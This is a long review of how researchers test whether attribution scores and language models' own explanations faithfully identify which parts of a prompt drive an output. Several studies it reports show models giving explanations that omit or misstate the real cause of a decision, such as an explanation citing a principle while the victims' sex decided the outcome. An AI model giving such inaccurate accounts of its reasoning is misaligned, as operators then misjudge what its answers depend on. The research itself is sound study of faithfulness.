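Dong and colleagues' other experiment concerns a whole component, the suffix "Give a short answer". They added it to prompts and recorded how much the word count of the output changed. They calculated the rank correlation across prompts between this change and the highest token score in the suffix. As a control, they correlated the same change with the highest token score in the rest of the prompt.

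On Llama-2, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 for the suffix and 0.10 to 0.17 for the rest of the prompt. PerbSim again did best, with 0.33 for the suffix and 0.12 for the rest. On GPT-3.5, the correlation was also higher for the suffix than for the rest with PerbSim (0.20 against 0.12) and PerbDis (0.21 against 0.13). With PerbLog it was lower for the suffix (−0.06 against 0.01), contrary to the prediction, although Dong and colleagues describe the hypothesis as confirmed for both models.

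This test is better than the first in one respect, because the scores and the measured effect are obtained differently. The scores come from masking single tokens, while the effect is the change in word count after adding a complete suffix, and word count is unlike any of the measures behind the scores. But the correlations are weak, and they compare the suffix across prompts. They suggest that the suffix tends to score higher where it shortens the output more, but do not show that it outranks the other components of the same prompt when its effect is larger than theirs.

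The control is also lenient, because there is little reason to expect a question word's score to predict the suffix's effect. The small positive correlations in the control may arise because open-ended questions produce long answers, which vary a lot after any edit and which the suffix can shorten a lot. If so, this would also inflate the correlations for the suffix.

### Removing the top sentences

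More recent tests remove the top-ranked sentences whole and compare the effect with that of removing random sentences. Pan and colleagues ran this test on their own bandit method, on ContextCite and on an approximation of Shapley values, limiting each to 40 model calls. The tasks were answering questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), summarising news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and answering questions about Wikipedia passages (TyDi QA). The table shows how much the average log-probability per token of Llama-3.1-8B's original response fell when the top-ranked sentences were removed.

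| Dataset | Sentences removed | Random | ContextCite | Shapley | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 0.024 | 0.429 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| HotpotQA | 3 | 0.062 | 0.591 | 0.614 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.103 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.717 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 1 | 0.073 | 0.358 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 3 | 0.224 | 0.801 | 0.843 | 0.840 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 5 | 0.389 | 1.025 | 1.041 | 1.129 |
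| TyDi QA | 1 | 0.069 | 0.429 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| TyDi QA | 3 | 0.240 | 0.579 | 0.803 | 0.813 |
| TyDi QA | 5 | 0.373 | 0.631 | 0.872 | 0.893 |

A fall of 0.521 means that a typical token of the response became about 41 per cent less likely, compared with 2 per cent when a random sentence was removed. All three rankings beat random removal in every row. They also did so on Qwen2.5-7B, where removing the top HotpotQA sentence caused a fall of 0.541 to 0.650, compared with 0.041 for a random one.

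The bandit method's top sentence had about 22 times the effect of a random one on HotpotQA, but between five and six times the effect in news summarization. Most sentences in a HotpotQA context have nothing to do with the question, so a random sentence is a weaker baseline there than in news summarization, where the summary draws on more of the article.

In the table, going from three to five removed sentences on HotpotQA added 0.041 for the bandit method, 0.034 for Shapley values, 0.041 for ContextCite and 0.041 for random removal. These results show no sign that the sentences ranked fourth and fifth mattered more than sentences picked at random, perhaps because removing the top three had already taken away most of what the response depended on. On the news articles, the same step added 0.289 for the bandit method and 0.165 for random removal, so the lower ranks still carried information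 there.

A ranking can also perform poorly because it was computed from too few calls. With 20 calls, removing the top HotpotQA sentence in the Shapley ranking caused a drop of only 0.265. With 100 calls, the drop was 0.520, nearly the same as the bandit method's 0.526, and removing five sentences caused a larger drop with the Shapley ranking (0.747) than with the bandit method (0.730).

Pan and colleagues also had the model write a new response and measured its similarity to the old one with BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings. On Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.509 to 0.601 after removing the top HotpotQA sentence, depending on the method, and 0.803 after removing a random one. Removing the top sentence clearly changed the responses more, but neither these scores nor the figures above measure the flip rate, which is how often the answer changed.

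### Keeping only the top parts

The removal tests above check whether the top-ranked components are necessary for the output. To test whether they are sufficient, experimenters keep them and remove the rest. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed the embeddings of the top K tokens in one test and of all the other tokens in the other, and recorded the probability of the correct next token. They repeated this for increasing K, plotted probability against K for each test, and computed the area under each curve. A good ranking gives a small area when the top tokens are removed and a large area when only they are kept.

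The table covers two of their datasets: SQuAD, in which the model answers a question about a paragraph, and IMDb, in which it judges the sentiment of a film review. The experimenters zeroed tokens only in the paragraph or review. Their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, traces the answer token backwards through the network. DePass, an earlier method, splits the network's computation into contributions from each token.

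| Ranking | SQuAD, remove | SQuAD, keep | IMDb, remove | IMDb, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.64 | 52.39 | 84.44 | 85.93 |
| Plain gradient | 49.95 | 46.68 | 84.52 | 84.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17.92 | 79.53 | 81.29 | 92.41 |
| Mean attention | 17.06 | 89.46 | 79.89 | 91.42 |
| DePass | 19.29 | 78.45 | 85.49 | 69.65 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 17.73 | 92.51 | 69.34 | 99.51 |

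The plain gradient was no better than chance on either dataset. The other methods did well on SQuAD, where the answer usually depends on one short span. On IMDb most of them barely beat random removal, and DePass was clearly worse than random at choosing which tokens to keep. Jantsch and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a review is spread across many tokens. The random row supports this, since the model could usually recover the sentiment from whatever tokens were left. If removing the top tokens from such a text has little effect, that is weak evidence against the ranking, because the answer may not depend on any small set of tokens.

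In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had a model turn a list of facts about a person into a biography. Each attribution method then selected the facts it identified as responsible for one sentence of that biography. The model wrote one new biography from only the selected facts and another from the remaining facts, and a separate model rated how far each entailed the original sentence. The method's score is the first rating minus the second.

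The paper's own method is a small network trained to predict which facts matter. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 0.620 − 0.512 = 0.108, a version of LIME that uses only the model's text scored 0.131, and random selection scored −0.244. On Gemma-2-9B, the three scores were 0.228, 0.250 and −0.283.

The negative scores make random selection look worse than it is. If a method picks half of the facts at random, the selected and remaining facts should do equally well on average, so the score should be about zero. If it picks fewer than half, the remaining facts will usually do better, which makes the score negative even though the selection is no worse than chance. A method that selected every fact would get an excellent score without ranking anything. Rezaee and colleagues selected every fact that a method scored positively, so the methods could differ in how many facts they selected as well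 as in which ones.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identifies the same problem in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. Suppose two methods rank the tokens identically, but one gives every token twice the score. It will keep twice as many tokens and so appear more faithful. The proposed correction raises each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed value $\pi$:

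$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens. After this correction, a new gradient-based method did well at identifying which tokens to remove, but no method was consistently best at identifying which to keep. Tests like Pan and colleagues', which remove a fixed number of parts, largely avoid the problem, though three long sentences still contain more text than three short ones.

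### Using removals to test removals

Many of these rankings come from removing parts of the prompt, and the tests then remove parts of the prompt again. Is that circular?

Some tests of a ranking are circular because they repeat the measurement that produced it. A leave-one-out ranking puts first the component whose removal causes the largest drop in log-probability. If the test removes that component and measures the same drop, no other ranking can do better. Comparing it with a random component does not help, because the largest drop is always at least as large as the average one. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar case, in which the test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

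Removing several components together is more informative, because the scores were not based on the combined effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* scores the sentences of a question and the steps of a model's reasoning mostly by removing them one at a time, then tests the ranking by removing up to the top 20 per cent together. Only the first point on the resulting curve repeats the original measurements, so the ranking could fail at the later points, for example if its top two sentences contained the same fact. On school mathematics problems with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, adding a large number of paired removals to the scoring raised the result only from 231.0 to 232.4, which suggests that the effects of single removals predicted those of joint removals fairly well. The test does not guarantee that the paper's method will win, since a competing method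 that scores changes in the whole distribution over tokens did equally well on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B.

This fits the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which calls an attribution faithful relative to a stated family of interventions if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance. By this definition, removing components is the right way to test scores meant to predict the effects of removal, as long as the test includes removals the method has not already tried. The definition also requires that the model was trained on inputs edited this way, and ordinary deletions may not meet that requirement.

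Another safeguard is to test a method with a different output measure from the one used to build it. Rezaee and colleagues prefer entailment because they consider it "circular evaluation" to judge methods built from token likelihoods by those same likelihoods. On Llama, leave-one-out and a version of LIME, both computed from likelihoods, still scored 0.123 and 0.149 on entailment, so their success does not depend on being tested with likelihoods.

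The choice of measure can still reverse the order of the methods. One of Rezaee and colleagues' baselines matches words in the facts to words in the biography without using the model. It scored highest by likelihood, with 0.725 against 0.421 for the text-only LIME and 0.124 for the trained network, but lowest of the three by entailment, with 0.060. They attribute its lead on likelihood to verbatim phrasing. Circularity cannot explain that lead, because word matching does not use likelihoods.

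In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the bandit and Shapley methods optimised or sampled the same log-probability measure that the main test uses, while ContextCite used log-odds. When they removed the top-ranked HotpotQA sentence on Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values beat ContextCite on log-probability (0.628 against 0.541), but ContextCite did slightly better on the similarity between the new and original responses (0.490 against 0.504, where lower is better). Some of the Shapley method's lead may therefore come from using the same measure as the test.

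A test can also edit the prompt differently from the method that produced the ranking. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, one after another in rank order, and tracked the probability of the output. One of the scoring methods they compared makes the same replacement, which should give it an advantage. Another, ReAGent, replaces words with plausible alternatives from a separate language model. On questions that require several steps, the areas under the probability curve for these two methods were 0.341 and 0.358 with Llama 3 8B, and 0.305 and 0.307 with Qwen 3 8B, where lower is better. ReAGent's ranking therefore predicted the effects of end-of-sequence replacement nearly as well as a ranking made with that replacement.

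The most independent check is to plant something whose role the experimenters know. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies features inside a model rather than parts of a prompt, uses sentences that each contain exactly one positive or negative word and deletes that word. If scores and measured effects do not correlate on ordinary text, either the scores are wrong or the test cannot detect correct ones. A planted cause helps distinguish these two explanations because a working test should detect it.

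Walker and Ewetz inserted the irrelevant text "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of mathematics questions. They then measured coverage, the share of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal portion of the credit. On Qwen 3 8B, Integrated Gradients and single-sentence replacement performed almost equally in the deletion test (0.204 and 0.195), but their coverage was 0.582 and 0.230. Rankings with similar deletion scores may therefore distribute credit very differently. A weakness of the coverage measure is that it assumes the model relies about equally on every original sentence.

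Pan and colleagues compared the rankings with human annotations in 200 HotpotQA examples. Annotators had marked the top-ranked sentence as a supporting fact in 78 per cent of examples for the bandit method, 68 per cent for Shapley values and 5.5 per cent for random scores. This check involves no removals, but it tests whether a person would need the top-ranked sentence to answer the question, and a model that learned the answer in training may not need it.

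## Changing the components that the model itself names first

An operator can ask the model which parts of the prompt most influenced its answer instead of using a scoring method. This takes one call, works with any provider and gives a ranking that anyone can read. But the model generates its explanation like any other text, so it may list factors that usually matter in such decisions, whether or not they mattered in this one. Experimenters can check the list much as they would a computed ranking, by changing the named components and running the model again.

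### Naming three of eighteen fields

Pawar and colleagues changed the components that the model named first in two tasks. One was the adviser task described earlier, with 100 synthetic client profiles. In the other, the model rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments from eight categories, such as profanity, harmful requests and jailbreak attempts (text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules). With each decision, the model also named three fields or risk categories as the most influential, in order.

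The model had to pick the names from a fixed list. In a preliminary comparison, models that could use their own words changed 93 per cent of the entries in their adviser explanations when they received the same input again, partly because a paraphrase counted as a change. With the fixed list, they still changed 24 per cent, so some of the mismatch with measured effects probably comes from the ranking's instability. The prompt also told the model to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether that feature alone would determine it. One ranking therefore had to express both necessity and sufficiency, although the two often rank the same factors differently.

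To measure necessity in the risk task, the experimenters deleted one risky segment. To measure sufficiency, they kept that segment and the ordinary request and deleted the other risky segments. As in the adviser task, they ran each edited prompt three times. They counted any change in the rating as a flip, so a drop from 5 to 4 counts the same as a drop from 5 to 1.

The table shows the average rank correlation between the order in which a model named its three factors and those factors' measured scores. Four of the paper's eight models are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning.

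| Model | Adviser, necessity | Adviser, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
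| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Counting GPT-5.4 once instead of four times would lower the average for adviser sufficiency to 0.304 and change the other averages by less than 0.02.

Without ties, a correlation between two rankings of three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and random rankings average 0. Swapping two neighbours in a correct ranking gives 0.5, so an average of 0.35 is better than chance but worse than making that mistake every time. Ties are common, however, because a factor's score from three valid trials can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Pawar and colleagues leave out responses in which all three named factors have the same score. This excludes the worst failures, in which none of the three had any effect, as well as responses in which changing any of them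 always changed the answer.

Changing the field the model named first led to a different adviser in 73.1 per cent of trials on average, compared with 58.3 per cent for the second-named field and 48.2 per cent for the third. Milder edits gave lower rates. Even after a drastic replacement of the first-named field, the model kept its original adviser in more than a quarter of trials.

Across all clients, how often models named a field correlated strongly with its average necessity (0.903), and financial goals, age and investible assets stood out on both measures. In the risk task the correlation was only 0.690. Models named jailbreak attempts more often than any other category when they were present, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had larger effects on the rating, by both necessity and sufficiency. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the explanations may emphasise whichever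 category seems most critical overall. The edits may also understate the effect of jailbreak attempts, since much of their danger comes from the requests they accompany. Deleting a jailbreak attempt may change little if the harmful request stays, and adding one to an ordinary request may look fairly harmless. Either way, an operator who relied on how often models named jailbreak attempts would overestimate how often the jailbreak text alone drives the rating.

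More reasoning improved GPT-5.4's choice of factors by one measure. Without reasoning, 76 per cent of its adviser explanations left out a field with a higher sufficiency score than one they cited. The share fell to 60, 48 and 40 per cent at low, medium and high effort, and in the risk task it fell from 25 per cent to 12, 9 and 3. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily, as the table shows. Ties may explain some of the decline in omissions. Sufficiency scores in the risk task were very low (averaging 0.042 for the third-named category), and if reasoning turned more of them into exact zeros, fewer omitted segments could outscore a cited one even if the model chose no better. Pawar and colleagues also tried four prompts that made the model simulate counterfactuals, critique its draft or otherwise work towards its ranking in stages, but none consistently improved agreement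 with necessity.

### The chance rate behind 57.6 per cent

The paper reports that in 57.6 per cent of adviser responses, at least one field the model did not cite had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three it did cite. For sufficiency, the figure was 58.1 per cent. In the risk task, the rates were 25.8 per cent for necessity and 8.9 per cent for sufficiency. These numbers are hard to interpret as failure rates without knowing what they would be for a model that cited fields at random.

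Suppose all 18 fields have different scores. An uncited field then beats the weakest cited one unless the model has cited exactly the three highest-scoring fields. There are 816 ways to choose three fields from 18 and only one of them is right, so a model citing at random would leave out a stronger field with probability

$$1-\frac{1}{\binom{18}{3}}=1-\frac{1}{816}\approx 99.9\%$$

A model that chooses three segments at random from a prompt with four risky segments has a 75 per cent chance of an omission, because only one of the four possible choices leaves nothing out. With three segments the chance is zero, because the model cites them all. If half of the prompts had four segments, the omission rate from random choice would be 37.5 per cent. The adviser explanations have a much higher omission rate than the risk explanations, at 57.6 against 25.8 per cent, but the adviser rate is far below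 its chance rate of 99.9 per cent, while the risk rate is fairly close to 37.5 per cent. Pawar and colleagues point out that the adviser task offers more alternatives, but they do not calculate a chance rate.

Ties lower the chance rate, because an uncited field counts only if its score is strictly higher. The table shows by how much in a simple case where each of the 18 fields scores 0 or 1.

| Fields that score 1 | Omission rate with random citing |
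|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 9 | 89.7% |
| 15 | 44.2% |
| 18 | 0% |

If 15 fields score 1, for example, three fields cited at random will all score 1 in 455 of the 816 cases, and no other three fields can score higher. Ties would therefore lower the random rate to 57.6 per cent only if, for many clients, almost none or almost all of the fields changed the answer.

The published averages suggest that an omission is impossible fairly often. The strongest uncited field had a mean necessity score of 0.698. If scores were always 0 or 1, that field would score 0 in about 30 per cent of responses, and none of those could contain an omission. The omission rate for these explanations could then be no higher than about 70 per cent, so 57.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks beside 99.9. An accurate benchmark would keep each client's measured scores, repeatedly draw three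 of the 18 fields at random and apply the same strict rule. This would take no further model calls.

The omission rate is also weak evidence about true effects, because the comparison selects both fields by their measured scores. It compares the highest of 15 uncited scores with the lowest of three cited ones. Suppose that changing any field leads to a different adviser with probability 0.2 in each trial, independently, so that no field has more reason to be cited than another. With three trials per field, the highest uncited score will average 0.64 and the lowest cited score 0.04, and the first will exceed the second in about 98 per cent of responses. The real experiment ran at temperature 0, where repeated trials mostly agree, so it contained less random error than this example. But each field was tested with only one replacement value, and any effect peculiar to that value would recur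 in all three trials.

The mean for the strongest uncited field (0.698) is close to the mean for the first-named field (0.731), but it averages the best of 15 measured results, while the model picked its first-named field before any measurements were made.

A pilot experiment shows how much this selection matters. Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 without reasoning to rank all the fields for 40 clients. The fourth-ranked field had a higher necessity score than the third-ranked one in only 7.7 per cent of responses, but in 55.0 per cent, at least one field ranked below third scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the top three. Experimenters could remove the bias by using one set of trials to find the strongest uncited field and the weakest cited one, then comparing the two in new trials with different replacement values.

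A comparison of whole sets is more favourable to the models than it first appears. The three cited fields had a mean necessity score of 0.584, and the three highest-scoring uncited fields had 0.561. Pawar and colleagues describe the sets as similar, but the uncited three were picked from 15 after the results were known, and they still scored slightly lower. The experiment gives an operator good reason to test uncited fields as well, since changing one of them often changed the adviser, but it does not show that the models chose their fields poorly.

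### Choosing among three parts of a prompt

The jigsaw puzzle comes from a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 divides each prompt into three parts and the tested model names only one. The correct answer is the part whose removal changes the tested model's output most often. The prompts cover school mathematics, programming, questions about social stereotypes and requests that may be harmful.

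Six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, named a correct part 81.2 per cent of the time on average. Changing the wording or format of the question made little difference, with averages between 78.7 and 82.0 per cent. But the scoring rule makes many of these questions easy. By default, the experiment takes one sample per prompt, so each removal either changes the answer or does not, and any part that ties for first place counts as correct. If no removal changes the answer, or all three do, every choice is correct. If two removals change it, a random guess is right two times in three. If all three parts tied in 60 per cent of prompts, and the rest were split evenly between prompts where one removal changes the answer and prompts where two do, random guessing would score 80 per cent.

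Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which always gives the answer (A, B or C) that is most often correct for that model. They call the difference skill, and the table gives it for three open-weight models that they also trained. The benchmark has nine tasks, including predicting whether an edit will change the answer and estimating the model's own accuracy.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
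|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the most influential part, untrained | −0.026 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Nine tasks, untrained | −0.007 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Seven tasks, untrained | −0.104 | −0.013 | −0.027 |
| Nine tasks, trained only to name the part | 0.061 | 0.119 | 0.132 |
| Nine tasks, trained on all tasks | 0.092 | 0.120 | 0.127 |

Before training, the three models were at best three percentage points better than a constant answer at naming the most influential part. Their average skill over seven of the nine tasks was negative. Their nine-task averages are higher because the other two tasks (predicting one's full output and proposing an edit that changes the answer) have a baseline of zero, so any success counts as skill. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of 18 models on the full benchmark, had an average skill of 0.147 over the nine tasks.

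Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct self-reports and a bonus for a valid answer format. It raised the nine-task average for every model, but the gains for models trained only to name the influential part are odd. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B had almost nothing to learn from this task, because any tied part was accepted and its answers already earned full reward. Yet training on this task alone improved the model's average as much as training on all the tasks.

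One likely reason is that the model learned to finish its answers. At the start of seven of its twelve training runs, GPT-OSS-20B ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no answer, which the benchmark scores as a wrong self-report. Shorter reasoning could raise the score on many tasks without improving the model's knowledge of its own behaviour.

If self-reports drew on special access to a model's own workings, a model should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate flip rates and then had them predict each other's behaviour. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Llama was the weaker predictor from the start, so this result does not rule out special access. In a pairing of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Zeng and colleagues found no basis in these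 mixed results for inferring special access. They interpret the gains from training as better prediction of behaviour, which could rest on general knowledge of how language models respond.

The models' mistakes are consistent with this. In one arithmetic problem, Alex's weight works out at 498 pounds, but the experimenters added a note that his recorded weight was 497. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the note would not change their answer, as would be true of a careful solver, but GPT-5.5 used the false figure in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. In the jigsaw example, Claude Opus 4.7 named an instruction that it had ignored, perhaps because a reader would expect an explicit instruction to matter.

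### Useful predictions and misplaced boundaries

Other researchers have found self-explanations more informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions based on real records, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the decision for a similar record that differed in at most two features, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivered:

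$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 6/20, or 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of records, NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent depending on the model. Randomness in a model's decisions makes an NSG of 100 per cent unattainable, but this was not the main limit. Qwen3-32B reached 35.6 per cent out of a possible 77.8 per cent.

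In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue and kill four men, or swerving and killing four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoided active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved. The victims' sex had decided the outcome, although the principle given in the explanation made sex irrelevant.

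*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with some of the same authors, reached a much more negative conclusion. The researchers asked seven models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. The inputs had only two to four features, and the researchers ran every combination, so they knew the smallest edit that would work. When asked only for an edit that would change the decision, the models nearly always succeeded, but their edits were larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to edit a house's features to raise its own price estimate above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data 46 per cent of the time.

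When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. In a task about predicting income, the share of edits that changed the decision fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest successful edit only 14.9 per cent of the time. Unstable decisions were not the main reason for the failures. When the experimenters reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of its failed edits failed under every wording.

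These findings are compatible because the tests have different requirements. An explanation can help an observer just by stating that an older patient is more likely to get a diagnosis of heart disease, but finding the smallest edit requires the model to identify the age at which its own answer changes. A model could easily get the direction of an effect right without getting the threshold right. The models in the 2025 study are also older, though its reasoning models did no better than the others.

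A ranking falls between these demands. It needs no thresholds, but the model must compare the sizes of several effects, and an explanation can get every direction right and still put the factors in the wrong order. The partial agreement in the adviser task is about what one would expect from a model with roughly correct general knowledge.

The two sides disagree more directly about where that knowledge comes from. In the 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision. Observers gained 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less NSG from these substitutes, depending on the family. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small, since a substitute still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. It also may not require introspection. A model that gives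 more weight to age than other models do may also be more likely to mention age, because the same learned associations affect both its decision and its explanation.

### Causes that explanations leave out

A free-text explanation can omit the decisive component. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) preceded multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, the sentence raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. A fixed list of components would at least have included the expert's opinion for the models to choose.

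Such an omission does not show how the model produced the explanation. The model may not use the sentence when writing the explanation, or it may use the sentence without mentioning it, and the text would look the same. Eftekharizadeh therefore intervened inside the networks. In the most promising case, editing a model's activations along a direction fitted to the expert's choice had a large effect on the explanation. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the expert had chosen. The experiments leave the question open, and prompt edits cannot settle it because they test whether a named component affected the answer, not how the model came to name it.

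A model may also detect an influence without reporting it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words or phrases into questions and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these judgements and the measured changes rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the influential insertions in their explanations.

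Rewarding a model during reinforcement learning for mentioning an insertion only if it had changed the answer raised the correlation between influence and mention to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions from a dataset not used in training. The improvement barely carried over to other kinds of insertion. Llama showed some transfer from random words to phrases expressing a user's opinion, but not the other way around, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Training can evidently make self-reports more accurate, but anyone relying on them would need to check them again for each new kind of component.

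### Objections to testing self-explanations with edits

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing perturbation tests do not suit self-explanations. One reason they give is that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and a trivial change such as a missing comma can alter its answer, so a changed answer need not reflect the content of the component that the experimenters edited. A model can also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, for example by still predicting a sentiment after the experimenters have removed every word that expresses one. Edited text may also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or reacts to the oddness.

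The points about randomness and trivial changes apply to the adviser experiment, which compares three edited runs with a single original answer. Both are reasons to repeat the original prompt and add control edits, but neither requires giving up the method. Unnatural text is a harder problem. Mayne and colleagues (2026) avoid it by using real records, but two features may change at once, so they cannot always attribute a changed decision to one of them.

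Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that the objection about knowledge from training has two sides. If a model says that certain words decided its answer, and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation may still be correct. As with the numbers in the jigsaw puzzle, the model may have used the words while they were there and relied on its training once they were gone. Replacing the words would be a better test than removing them.

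Pawar and colleagues are also concerned that asking for an explanation can influence the decision. They had the model decide and explain in one response, so their results describe decisions made when the prompt also asks for reasons. The decisions may be somewhat different when an operator runs the model without that request and asks for reasons only after something goes wrong.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, for instance by giving a doctor arguments to weigh before making a diagnosis. Such arguments can be useful even if they played no part in the model's own answer. But the researchers also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and an operator deciding which field to monitor needs to know what the model's answer depends on. For that purpose, their proposal still requires a test of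 faithfulness. Changing the named field is the most direct test for someone who can see only the model's inputs and outputs.

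## Deleting, replacing or rewording a component

The same field may have a high flip rate under one edit and a low one under another. Suppose a client's profile contains the line "Age: 60–69" and the model recommends an adviser who specialises in retirement. The table lists five ways to edit that line.

| Edit | New text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line | (none) | Would the model choose someone else if the profile never mentioned age? |
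| Mark it as missing | Age: [UNKNOWN] | Would it choose someone else if the age field had no value? |
| Opposite value | Age: 20–29 | Would it choose someone else for a much younger client? |
| Near value | Age: 50–59 | Would it choose someone else for a slightly younger client? |
| Reword | Age: in their sixties | Would it choose someone else if the same fact had different wording? |

A model might recommend the retirement specialist to everyone aged 50 or over and, if the profile gives no age, infer from the occupation "retired" that the client is old. Replacing the age with the opposite value would give a flip rate of 1, while deleting it, rewording it or replacing it with the near value would give 0. Replacing it with [UNKNOWN] could give either, depending on whether the model still infers age from the occupation. Each edit compares the original prompt with a different alternative, so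 none of these is the true flip rate of age.

Replacing a component with an opposite value also adds information. Another model might recommend adviser A by default, and adviser B only to clients under 30. Changing 60–69 to 20–29 would then flip the answer every time, but deleting the age would change nothing. The flip shows that the model treats clients in their sixties differently from clients in their twenties, but not that it needed the original age to recommend adviser A.

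Deleting text also differs from masking it. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out that a mask indicates to the model that text is hidden. In one example, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and the stories were negative on average. Without the word "horrible", the average was positive. Deleting the word leaves an ordinary request, but replacing it with underscores leaves a blank that a model may fill in. Goethals and colleagues mostly used underscores and found that special mask tokens gave comparable results, so the choice of mask may matter little. This does not show that masking and deletion are interchangeable.

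If rewording a component flips the answer, the model is reacting to the form of the text. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses harmless edits as a baseline for judging meaningful ones.

### Opposite, missing and similar values

Pawar and colleagues compared several edits on two of their eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main adviser results come from replacing values with their opposites, because a missing value might itself affect the recommendation. The table shows the mean necessity scores of the components the models named first, second and third.

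| Task and edit | Named first | Named second | Named third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, opposite value | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
| Adviser, [UNKNOWN] | 0.531 | 0.335 | 0.254 |
| Risk rating, similar segment | 0.311 | 0.331 | 0.307 |

In the adviser task, the scores fall from the first-named field to the third under both edits. They also fall with near values, although the first-named field scores only 0.412, compared with 0.573 for opposite values on the same clients. Fields named earlier therefore have larger effects on average under all three edits.

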